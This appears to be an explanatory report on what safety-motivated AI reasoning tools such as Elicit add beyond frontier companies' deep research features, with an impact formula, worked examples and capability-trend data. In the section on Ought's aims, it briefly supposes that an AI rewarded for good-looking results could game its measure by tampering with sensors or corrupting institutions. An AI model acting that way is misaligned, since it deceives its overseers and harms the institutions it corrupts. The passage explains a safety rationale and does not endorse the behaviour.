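# What safety-motivated AI tools for better reasoning add when frontier companies build similar products

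## The projects, the products beside them and the question of added impact

Epistemic tools are software that helps people or institutions form accurate beliefs, for example by finding evidence, forecasting events or checking claims. Some nonprofits, philanthropic funders and mission-driven companies build AI versions of these tools because they think better reasoning will make the arrival of powerful AI safer. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now ship products that do much of the same work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anyone who funds or staffs the smaller projects therefore has to ask what they achieve that would not have happened anyway.

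A cardiologist who wants the best studies on cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker makes the two sides of a failing heart beat in step, can ask ChatGPT or Elicit. Elicit is a research assistant that Ought, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, developed and later spun off as a company. For *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026) put four questions about the therapy, each worded four ways, to the free versions of ChatGPT-5, Elicit and two other AI tools, Consensus and Scite. They also searched the medical database PubMed. Three heart-rhythm specialists then rated every article without knowing which tool had found it. In the median search, 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles met the specialists' standard of relevance and 60% were among the references they considered key. Scite came last,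 with 20% and 10%, and Elicit scored between ChatGPT-5 and Scite.

The result is narrow because all four questions concern one treatment, the researchers ran each prompt once, and they used Elicit's free plan, when a paid one might have done better. ChatGPT-5 became less reliable when they asked it for longer lists, and 17% of those references did not exist. They did not ask Elicit for longer lists.

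Even if ChatGPT clearly beat Elicit across a broad range of tasks, we still wouldn't know what difference Elicit has made. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. If the cardiologist would otherwise have opened Consensus and found the same papers that afternoon, Elicit added almost nothing to her search, however good its answer was. But if she started using Elicit early and would otherwise have searched by hand until a general assistant could do the job, Elicit gave her years of easier searching, even if ChatGPT later overtook it. The second case is at least consistent with the dates, since Elicit has released features to users since 2021, while Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) introduced a Research feature in Claude only in April 2025.

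### What the tools consist of

Small toolmakers mostly build on other companies' models. Times Higher Education's *Beyond search* describes research assistants that repurpose frontier developers' models, such as Elicit, which uses different versions of ChatGPT and Claude for different parts of the research process. Toolmakers usually get access through a model API, a paid connection that lets outside software send requests to a company's model. An API can also provide access to more than a model. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Haas and Basu Mallick (2025) announced that developers could embed Google's research agent in their applications.

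A company like Elicit thus buys from the companies it competes with. It gains from every improvement in their models, but so do its rivals. It can switch suppliers, and in December 2025 it compared models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and rated Claude Opus 4.5 best at extracting data and writing reports. It could also do without the API by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. West Virginia University has suggested that university labs short of computing resources consider one such model, K2.6, because it has no API fees and lets a lab keep its data on its own machines.

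The toolmaker's addition is largely a scaffold, meaning code, prompts and search steps wrapped around a model to make it better at one task. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an example from FutureSearch, a forecasting startup. The article's writer asked how likely it was that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The scaffold split the research among several subagents, which are further runs of a model working on parts of the question. It returned an answer of 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8.

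It is harder to say how much a scaffold improves on the plain model. In August 2026 Elicit reported that its Research Agent identified 76.7% of the key considerations in a set of drug-development decisions, against 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max, a general model. Elicit wrote the benchmark itself, around the kind of reasoning it designed the agent to do, so an outside test could well find a smaller gap.

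Frontier developers build scaffolds too. A deep research mode is an assistant feature that runs many searches, reads the results and writes a cited report. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a version in which the user states the outcome she needs and ChatGPT drafts a research plan that she can edit. She can interrupt the work to change its focus or sources, and she can check the report through its links. OpenAI extended the feature to ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Someone who already pays for ChatGPT now needs a reason to subscribe to a specialised research tool as well.

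### Why safety-minded people build them

The safety case for these tools is that they could help governments and AI companies make better decisions as AI advances. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people handle new dangers better when they can see them coming, and that good forecasts, fact-checking and advice could prevent catastrophic mistakes. Forethought accepts that the market would eventually produce most such applications, and doubts that anyone could bring a key one forward by decades. The gain may be only weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, though it might be years for neglected ones. But AI capabilities can change a lot in a few months when progress is fast, so a modest speed-up might put a protective tool in place before the danger it guards against. Speeding up a helpful tool also requires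 no one's consent, whereas delaying a harmful one often requires many parties to agree. Forethought therefore suggested that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (threats of human extinction or permanent ruin) should already be focusing on such applications.

The case for these tools depends heavily on better information leading to better decisions. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) defends this step by arguing that hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, so most of the takeover risk comes from misjudgement. It estimates that the risk would more than halve if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. That figure is a personal guess with no data behind it, and it assumes people already hold those beliefs, which no tool can achieve alone. Astral Codex Ten is more pessimistic about whether people will use better information.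 Well-informed people with excellent assistants on their phones still post claims that a quick check would refute, and the essay sees little reason to expect AI forecasters to change that soon.

### The field in late 2026

The two groups of products overlap most in research and literature tools. Elicit was still publishing updates in November 2026. For *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July and August 2026. Google also has Scholar Labs. According to *Eliot* (2026), it breaks a detailed question into topics and relationships, searches Google Scholar for each and explains why a paper is relevant.

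In forecasting, the closest competitor is often a general model asked for a probability. Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, scores AI systems and humans on a common scale. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts. In Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?*, its head recounts having previously been chief technology officer of Metaculus. FutureSearch is only loosely "mission-driven", since it also claims to beat the stock market, but Forethought's 2024 essay lists it among projects relevant to AI for better reasoning. Frontier developers have also begun to display other people's forecasts. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* reported that Google shows odds from Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on future events, in its search results and on Google Finance. ChatGPT's display of Kalshi odds covered only the 2026 football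 World Cup.

The table lists designs, not working software, for fact-checking and group deliberation. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) propose tools that make it easier to track what is trustworthy, in the hope that honesty will then be rewarded. A wider series from Forethought sketches tools for reasoning and coordination. Forethought had already described one application, automated negotiation, in 2025. In such a negotiation, an AI system could process each party's private information without revealing it to the others.

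| Kind of tool | Mission-driven work | Nearest frontier product |
|---|---|---|
| Research and literature | Elicit | Deep research in ChatGPT; Research in Claude; Gemini Deep Research; Google's Scholar Labs |
| Forecasting | Metaculus; FutureSearch | ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini asked for a probability; market odds in Google Search and Google Finance |
| Fact-checking | Forethought's designs for tracking what is trustworthy (proposals) | Deep research reports with links to their sources |
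| Group deliberation | Forethought's designs for coordination tools (proposals) | Shared projects and folders in ChatGPT |

In the lower two rows, the products match the projects only loosely. A cited report helps one reader check one claim, but it is not a public record of who has been reliable. OpenAI's shared folders let colleagues work from the same files, which is different from helping people who disagree reach a common view.

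### Useful, needed, or decisive?

Arguments about these tools often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether a tool is useful, whether anyone needs it given the alternatives, and whether this particular organisation changes the outcome by building it.

A tool is useful if it is better than having no tool. Elicit seems useful by this standard. Elicit quotes a clinical director at a large drug company who says the tool cuts literature work from weeks to days. This is a vendor's testimonial, but Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026) also reports agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies, and buyers of that size presumably see some benefit.

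Need is a harder test, because it compares the tool with the best alternative available to the user, and that alternative keeps improving. On this test, the cardiology comparison counts against Elicit for short reading lists on that topic. Elicit argues that the need will last because models have improved fastest where answers are easy to check, as in programming, and more slowly at judgements such as whether a strategy will work. The company therefore tries to break hard judgements into steps that a model or a person can verify. A commenter on Forethought's *AI for epistemics* describes the same gap as a user, saying they can't yet trust an AI system's answer about whether a paper in an unfamiliar field is sound. Tools that structure and check reasoning will still have many uses if that gap persists, but many of them, including good ones, will lose their advantage if the next few general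 models close it.

Neither comparison settles whether the organisation mattered, because even if a tool was useful and needed, a competitor might have built it a month later. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that companies may already have taken the best opportunities, that a mission-driven project may displace equivalent commercial work, and that new models may make the project's output irrelevant. It argues that speeding up development can still matter if the speed-up comes at a crucial time or lasts long enough to compound, and that projects can look for areas where companies are slow or uninterested.

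A tool can also satisfy many users without doing much for AI safety. Elicit chose health economics, the work of estimating whether drugs are worth their cost, as its first main market because it pays well and demands careful reasoning across fields. The company acknowledges that this is not the most central domain for managing the arrival of advanced AI, and it plans to expand into policy and government. Until then, most of its sales show demand for better drug-pricing analysis, and their value for AI safety depends on whether the methods, relationships and revenue carry over.

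A project can also matter without a popular product. Forethought's 2024 essay favours benchmarks, because a good test of forecasting or strategic judgement may lead frontier developers to work for years on improving at it. It also favours demonstrations that persuade AI companies and governments to invest in such tools early. Such work might have few direct users, and its entire effect might be on another developer's model. Crediting the project would still require showing that the developer would not have acted as soon without it, and outsiders rarely see how a developer made that choice.

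## Calculating added impact: speed-up, substitution and obsolescence

A short formula for counterfactual impact separates the things a funder would have to know. Let q1(t) be the useful service people get in month t if the project exists, counting every tool they use and not only the project's own. Let q0(t) be the useful service they would get that month if the project had never existed. Useful service could mean literature questions answered well or false claims caught, as long as both quantities use the same unit. The project adds q1(t) − q0(t) in that month, which is negative if it has displaced something better.

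Months differ in importance. A good forecast of what a new AI system can do is worth more while a government is deciding how to regulate the system than it is two years later. Each month therefore gets a weight, w(t), for how much good reasoning matters at that moment. The project's added value is the sum over all months:

added value = Σ w(t) × [q1(t) − q0(t)]

A speed-up is the time by which a project brings forward a capability or its use. It creates a gap between q1 and q0. Substitution narrows this gap because part of the project's output replaces work that others would have done. The gap closes as general models or their built-in features catch up with the tool and make it obsolete.

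### A worked example

Suppose a nonprofit releases a tool and a frontier developer releases an equally good feature some months later, to the same users. Before the nonprofit's release, q1 and q0 are equal because the tool doesn't exist yet. After the company's release they are equal again, because users would have had the feature anyway. Only the months in between count. If those months all have a weight of 1, the sum reduces to a multiplication:

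added value = lead time × monthly value × share of users who had no substitute

In an example with invented numbers, the tool is worth 100 units a month and has a lead of 10 months, and 40% of its users could have used something just as good. The added value is 10 × 100 × 0.6, or 600 units. The tool's usage statistics would reflect all 1,000 units it delivers over that period, including the 400 its users would have got elsewhere.

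The total depends heavily on some of the simplifications behind the multiplication. If the substitute is only half as good as the tool, the 40% who could have used the substitute still gain something from the tool, and the total rises to 800. If the tool's advantage shrinks steadily to zero over the ten months as general models catch up, the total falls to about 300.

Weights can matter more than either. Suppose a government is choosing its AI rules in the last two of the ten months, and good reasoning then matters five times as much as usual. The first eight months contribute 480 units and the last two contribute 600, for a total of 1,080. If a company released its version two months sooner, it would shorten the lead by only a fifth but remove more than half of the total.

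Staff and money also have other uses. If the same team could have produced 400 units by working on something else, choosing this tool, which added 600 units, gained only 200.

### When the project changes what the company does

The calculation so far assumes that the company's release date is fixed, but a small project can change it. The project can bring the release forward if its tool becomes popular, which shows a frontier developer that people want the product, or if it publishes a method that the company's engineers can copy. It can also delay the release by hiring people who would have built the company's version or by signing up the customers who would have justified it.

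Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the company's later version is worth 1,000 units a month because it reaches far more people. If it arrives on the same date with or without the project, its value cancels out and the project's added value is still 600. The table shows what happens if the project moves that date by a month.

| Effect on the company's release | Calculation | Added value |
|---|---|---|
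| None | 10 months × 60 | 600 |
| One month earlier | 9 months × 60, plus one month × (1,000 − 40) | 1,500 |
| One month later | 10 months × 60, plus one month × (100 − 1,000) | −300 |

Moving the release one month earlier or later changes the total by 900 units, which is more than the tool's entire direct benefit. The change is 900 rather than 1,000 because users without the company's product still have the nonprofit's tool, which is worth 100 units a month. A delay of about 20 days would cancel the direct benefit.

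The indirect effect isn't always larger, though, because its probability may be low. A 10% chance of bringing the release forward by a month, with no chance of delaying it, adds only 90 units in expectation. If the company's version were worth 10,000 units a month, the same chance would add 990. If a delay were just as likely as an advance, the two would cancel. A funder relying on this effect therefore needs a reason to expect an advance rather than a delay, and evidence that the company's product is much bigger.

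A project might also speed up AI progress in general, which would change both the weights and q0 for every later month. In its appendices to *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought argues that this effect is very small for tools peripheral to AI development, such as automated negotiation. These tools might attract investment to AI through hype, but they also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automating research is different because success in one field may help automate others, and Forethought would count any harmful acceleration against such a project. A research assistant is closer to that case than a negotiation tool. One commenter on the essay also worried that difficult benchmarks may push developers to race more than they help people understand what models can do.

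### Why a speed-up may come to nothing

Forethought thinks strong, lasting boosts to an application will generally be hard to achieve, and gives four reasons an attempt might fail. The simplest is that companies may have already taken the best opportunities, so a new tool would have only a short lead over their products, or most of its users would have a substitute.

Investors may also respond to the project. If a philanthropist pays for a forecasting tool, a company that would have paid for a similar one may put its money elsewhere, moving total investment back toward what it would have been without the project. Economists call this crowding out. The project can then have many users while q1 barely exceeds q0. Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust. If so, the ten-month lead in the example would end before the market had fully adjusted, and crowding out would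 remove only part of the 600 units. But Forethought wrote this in March 2025, and companies that build software with AI may now react faster.

Automation can make the work very easy to repeat. A team might spend a year on software that a general coding agent could reproduce in a week two years later. Early users still benefit in the meantime, but the head start doesn't compound, because a latecomer can reach the same point with little effort. Forethought concludes that if people can wait and have a job done with little effort later, they may do better to spend their time on something else now. Its appendices suggest choosing work that AI will automate more slowly, such as work that needs human input or experiments limited by the speed of biological processes.

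Cheap software has not yet filled every gap. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that developers could already build highly useful versions of several applications but haven't, and that investment in development is now a bigger bottleneck than the models. It expects the bottleneck to shift again once AI can use large amounts of computing power to design and engineer products, because anyone with enough computing power could then direct it at epistemic tools. Frontier developers have a great deal of computing power, so today's gap suggests that safety-motivated builders have an opening but is only weak evidence that they would keep a lead for long.

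Finally, the technology may change so much that the work becomes irrelevant. Forethought gives the example of older automated translation systems, which deep learning made obsolete. It recommends aiming at the near future, which is easier to predict, and favoring general work, such as collecting high-quality data, over code that improves one particular model. Forethought had similarly advised in 2024 against work that larger models or commercial incentives would soon swamp.

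Forethought thinks a scaffold can be worth building even if the next model will make it obsolete, as long as it helps during a critical period or produces data that speeds up later work. In the formula, a critical period is a series of consecutive months with high weights. The argument is sound, but it depends on someone recognising those months in advance and getting a working tool to the right people in time.

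These replies are also hard to combine. Near-term products are easiest to predict, but many of them are also obvious to companies. Neglected applications give a team a longer lead over companies, but a project that takes years to become useful is more likely to be made obsolete by changes in the technology. The best candidates would be tools that a team can build soon and that companies have little reason to build.

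### Weeks for some products, years for others

Forethought's range of possible speed-ups, from weeks to years, is wide enough to reverse a ranking based on popularity. In another invented example, a popular research assistant is worth 1,000 units a month, but it leads by only three weeks and 90% of its users have a good substitute, so it adds about 75 units. A neglected tool for public officials is worth 50 units a month, but it leads by two years and only 10% of its users have a substitute, so it adds 1,080 units.

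This favours neglected tools only if people use them. A tool may be neglected because the people who would benefit can't pay for it, which makes it a good opportunity for philanthropy. Or it may be neglected because hardly anyone wants it, in which case the figure of 50 units a month is too high and even a long lead is worth little.

Some readers of Forethought's essay doubted that epistemic tools belong among the neglected applications. One commenter thought that companies would mostly build them by default, because politicians, business leaders and academics would all like to know which policies will be popular and which papers will hold up. Negotiation tools would also have a market in corporate mergers. The commenter wanted closer to 5% of people working on existential risk to concentrate on AI applications, rather than the 30% or so that Forethought suggested. They would focus on automating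 research into AI safety and governance, because companies have less incentive to do that work and people in the field have judgement about it that is hard to buy. By contrast, people in the field could hire outside contractors to build a user interface or feed their own data into a general app.

Someone replying in the same discussion agreed that epistemic tools would eventually find markets, but argued that a modest speed-up can be enough and that the most useful tools for managing AI are not obviously the most profitable ones. They added that, by the same logic, companies would also fund safety research by default, since whoever is winning the race to build powerful AI has a clear interest in it.

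The two sides are closer than they appear from the 5% and 30% figures. The commenter agreed that extra effort could speed these tools up somewhat, so they mostly disagree about how many months that effort would save and what else the same people could do. The commenter's case looks strongest for literature search and general forecasting, where frontier products already overlap with the smaller tools. It is weaker for something like a public record of who has made reliable claims, which might benefit many people but which few would pay for.

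### How fast a lead erodes

The length of a lead depends partly on how fast general models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this progress with the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model should complete half the time. METR once estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* had already found a tenfold pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure shows no slowdown yet.

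The research organisation Epoch AI instead uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature had improved by 6 points a year.

The table applies these rates to the ten-month lead. The middle column shows how far general models advance in ten months. The last column shows how long a tool's advantage lasts at the faster rate if it would have lasted ten months at the slower one.

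| Rate of progress in general models | Progress during a ten-month lead | Time to close the same advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles every 7 months | 2.7-fold | 10 months |
| Task length doubles every 3.6 months | 6.9-fold | 5.1 months |
| Index rises 6 points a year | 5 points | 10 months |
| Index rises 14 points a year | 11.7 points | 4.3 months |

A ten-month lead therefore covers much more capability than it used to. Someone who gets a tool ten months early is now further ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and more can go wrong in those months that the tool might help prevent. But if a toolmaker's advantage is a fixed amount of capability, its lead also becomes shorter. In the worked example, shortening the lead from 10 months to between 4.3 and 5.1 would cut the added value from 600 units to between 260 and 310.

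Whether faster progress makes these projects more or less valuable depends on the weight given to each month. If progress doubles in speed and the lead halves, a project has half as many months to help, so its value stays the same only if each month matters twice as much. Forethought's case for small speed-ups requires the stakes per month to rise at least in proportion to the speed of progress. That is plausible when AI is changing fast, but neither METR nor Epoch AI measured it.

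Frontier models now hold the lead over one another for less time. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year, from March 2023 until the end of February 2024. OpenAI's record-setting models from February, March and April 2026 each held it for four to seven weeks. Some of these changes in the lead are too small to be sure of. For instance, Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by less than one point, and the margins of error on both scores are several points wide.

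The pace seems to have risen further since then. The website Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, puts the top score at 174, compared with about 162 in June. That would be a rise of some 12 points in about half a year, when the earlier trend implied 7. The comparison is rough, because the two sources also give different scores for GPT-4, at 122 and 126. METR studied Anthropic's progress more closely. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.) METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence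 METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

### How far these rates apply to epistemic tools

Neither measure translates directly into months of lead for a research or forecasting tool. Even within software, equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem affects every measure of AI ability, because none has steps of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale. The increase from 2.7 to 6.9 therefore doesn't show that a ten-month lead is now worth exactly 2.6 times as much.

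The doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

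Some evidence also supports Elicit's view that judgement improves more slowly than programming. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration in measures that focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and it warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some tasks that a computer can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

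Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths derived from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

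A tool that helps a reader decide whether a study is sound may therefore keep its lead for longer than the table implies, while one that mainly finds papers may lose it at closer to the table's rate. This is an inference from other kinds of task, so the exact number of months deserves little weight.

A toolmaker can build on better general models too, so their release doesn't automatically erode its lead. If its scaffold adds as much to the new model as it did to the old one, the toolmaker stays ahead. It falls behind when the new model does on its own what the scaffold was built to do, or when the frontier developer builds an equally good scaffold. A funder should ask for the gap between the tool and the plain model to be measured again after each major release, because a rise in the tool's score could come entirely from the underlying model.

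### What nobody can observe

q0 is the hardest term to estimate because it is counterfactual. A funder has to forecast it before a project starts, and even specialists find the relevant trends hard to predict. In January 2026, when the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged that forecast much too conservative, because a model released two and a half months after the previous leader had reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. A funder making a two-year grant has to make similar guesses about several companies at once.

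Other parts of the formula can be only partly measured. A toolmaker can count its searches, but it can't tell from the logs whether a search changed a minister's mind or changed nothing. It can ask users what they would have done without the tool, but they may not know which alternatives were available. The weights are guesses until the critical months have passed, and often remain guesses afterwards.

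Release dates are the easiest stand-in for q0. The time between a nonprofit releasing a feature and a frontier developer releasing a similar one gives a first estimate of the nonprofit's lead. This estimate can mislead because the two products may differ in quality, or a third company may already have offered something similar. For example, Claude's Research feature came nearly four years after Elicit's first features, but that doesn't give Elicit a four-year lead, because its users could also have turned to Consensus.

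Release dates also mislead when the project influenced the company, and the error can be large. In the invented example, the tool is worth 100 units a month and the company version 1,000. Suppose the company releases its version after ten months. An observer would see the same ten-month gap in each of three cases. If the company would have released then anyway, the project added 600 units. If it would otherwise have waited until after month 20, but released early because it saw the tool succeed, the project added 10,200. If it would have released after month 5, but held back because the nonprofit seemed to have the market covered, the project subtracted 4,200.

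Evidence about rivals' plans could help tell these cases apart. An internal roadmap, or job adverts for the team that built the feature, would suggest that the company would have built it anyway if they predate the nonprofit's tool. Former employees may later describe what prompted the decision. But outsiders seldom see roadmaps, and companies often cancel or postpone what is on them. Companies also have a reason to say that they had the idea first.

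Natural experiments are events that change access to a tool for reasons unrelated to how much people need it, such as an outage, a sudden price rise or a launch in one country before another. If an AI research assistant went offline for a week and its users finished the same reviews on time with ChatGPT, they evidently had a good substitute. If the reviews stopped, the users may have had no substitute, or they may have waited for the tool to return. With a staggered launch, researchers can compare similar users in two countries for months. But frontier developers usually plan products for many countries at once. If the tool led a developer to release a feature earlier, users in both countries would get it earlier, and the comparison would miss that effect.

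## General assistants and specialised research tools: the case of Elicit

Elicit's record is long enough to test these estimates. The tool has been available since 2021, its founders wrote down early what they hoped it would achieve, and the general assistants that now do similar work have known release dates.

### How a general product absorbs a specialised one

Absorption, in which a general product takes over a specialised tool's function, usually starts when general models learn a task that toolmakers had to assemble from parts. Ought built Elicit's first literature-review workflow by connecting separate language-model steps for searching, summarising and classifying. Frontier developers have since trained models to do more of that sequence in one go. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme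 Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a large shift towards this training. It works only where results can be scored, which at first meant mathematics, logic and code. According to an explanation that Willison (2025) published, it now also covers factual questions that take several searches to answer, and developers probably trained their "deep search" models this way.

The developer then adds a search engine, links to sources and a report format. Tay (2025), in *"Deep Research" Literature tools what are they and how are they different?*, compared the results from a university librarian's point of view. Ordinary AI search tools answered in seconds with a few paragraphs, while OpenAI's deep research mode took minutes and, in Tay's example, produced a report of just under 10,000 words.

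The developer also adds the feature to a product people already pay for. In March 2025, ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscriptions included deep research, whereas Elicit's free plan limited reports to ten references.

The specialist can then move to harder work or to a narrower market, and Elicit has done both. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview with Elicit's founders, Jungwon Byun says Elicit is mostly trying to match other tools on quick, lightweight questions. Byun sees its advantage in jobs where a researcher needs to apply exactly the same process to 10,000 documents, drugs or genes.

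A specialist might give up the easy questions because general assistants have so many more users. Elicit had more than 400,000 monthly users in February 2025, the month OpenAI launched deep research. The largest general assistants have more than 100 million users, but even one with 100 million would reach as many people as Elicit if one user in 250 tried its research mode each month. It could take most of the casual demand even with a somewhat worse product.

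A specialist tool can also reach users through general assistants. In July 2026 Elicit announced a connector for Claude and a plugin for ChatGPT, which let people get Elicit's results within those assistants. This makes Elicit a component of products that might otherwise have replaced it, but it also makes Elicit even more dependent on its competitors.

### What Ought set out to do

Elicit grew out of experiments with human participants. From 2018, its team worked on factored cognition, the idea of splitting a large reasoning task into small pieces that different people or models can solve separately. At first, participants broke down whole tasks. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes how the team then turned to breaking down evaluation, or judging whether a piece of reasoning is good.

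For one of these experiments, Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was plausible. In the baseline condition, where judges saw a claim with no argument, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones (Ought 2020). Judging step by step exposed some of the invalid arguments, but participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about. So Ought had little evidence that people could reason reliably in small pieces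 when it began building a product on that idea.

By then language models could do many of the small pieces. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) presents the case for Elicit as a choice between two ways of supervising an AI system. Outcome supervision rewards whatever leads to good final results, while process supervision checks that each step makes sense, much as engineers could expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. To answer whether iron supplements would help someone, a process-based system might clarify the question, search for papers, discard studies with weak methods or the wrong population, and combine the rest, and a reader could inspect every step.

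Ought expected two benefits from this. The first was that AI would become more useful for policy, long-range forecasting and research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Results in these areas arrive slowly or never, so developers have little feedback to train AI on, whereas they can easily measure whether a video keeps people watching. Ought called this an improvement in "differential capabilities" because it would help some uses of AI more than others.

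The second benefit was safety. If people reward a capable system for results that look good, gaming the measure may be easier than doing the work. In the worst case, the system might tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions to get a high score. Ought thought that developers might avoid this if they understood each component's purpose and trained it only for that purpose.

Ought acknowledged that structured systems for vision and language had lost badly to systems trained end to end, in which developers adjust all the parts together to improve one final score. It also acknowledged that almost any process-based system could score higher, at least on a single metric, if someone trained it this way, though its parts would gradually stop being understandable. Ought hoped that good process-based tools would weaken the pressure to train systems end to end. It thought the world would probably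 be in good shape if most systems were still largely process-based when AI became transformative.

Ought defined success for Elicit as radically increasing the amount of good reasoning in the world and showing that a system made of understandable steps could scale, so attracting users was not enough.

### From nonprofit to company

In April 2022 about 1,500 people used Elicit each month. A commenter on Ought's announcement asked whether Ought had considered focusing less on making a commercially successful product and more on designing safe systems. A founder replied that Ought was a nonprofit with no obligation to succeed commercially, and would pursue commercial success only as far as it helped people reason in line with their values. The founder added that a widely adopted product would still be the best outcome.

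By September 2023 Elicit belonged to a company with outside investors. Ought had sold the intellectual property and transferred most of its staff to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. An independent board made up of Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt approved the sale, with an independent valuation and advice from nonprofit lawyers. According to Ought, none of the three had a conflict of interest in the new company. Ought kept a stake in Elicit, expected to do very little for a few years, and might resume work if the company returns profits to its investors.

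The board's main argument was that a company could raise money and grow, and Elicit did both.

| Date | Funding | Users |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Nonprofit | About 1,500 a month |
| September 2023 | $9 million seed round | Over 200,000 a month |
| February 2025 | $22 million at a $100 million valuation | Over 400,000 a month |
| October 2026 | – | "Over 5 million researchers" in total |

Elicit's monthly users grew more than 130-fold over the first interval in the table but only doubled over the second, though both lasted 17 months. General deep research modes can't explain most of that slowdown, because Google launched the first one when the second interval was nearly over. Very fast growth from a tiny base also rarely lasts. The latest figure, from Elicit's home page, doesn't appear to be a monthly count, so we can't use it to tell whether people left after those modes arrived.

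Elicit has lasted but changed a great deal. Its other co-founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, tells The Cognitive Revolution that it began by searching and summarising papers, moved on to a fixed sequence of steps for systematic reviews, and now relies on flexible research agents. A systematic review collects and assesses all the evidence on a question by rules set in advance. The team began rebuilding Elicit around agents in March or April 2025 and released the first public version that December. Until then, according to Elicit (2025), users had to leave the site to compare regulatory filings or company announcements.

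In March 2026 Elicit opened a preview of an API that let outside software search its papers and request reports, and in August it launched the full Research Agent. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) announced recurring tasks at the end of September. For example, a user can ask the agent to look every Monday for new evidence on a cancer therapy, revise an existing summary and explain what changed.

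### How long was Elicit ahead?

Google launched Gemini Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI followed with deep research in February 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its own version about two weeks after OpenAI. Ought built its literature-review workflow during 2021 but did not give an exact launch date. The table counts from April 2022 because the workflow was certainly in use by then. Counting from the end of 2021 would add about four months to the first row.

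| Function | Elicit | Compared with Google | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search papers and summarise their findings | By April 2022 | 32 months ahead | 34 months ahead |
| Write a full cited report automatically | February 2025 | 2 months behind | Same month |
| Search the wider web as well as papers | December 2025 | 12 months behind | 10 months behind |

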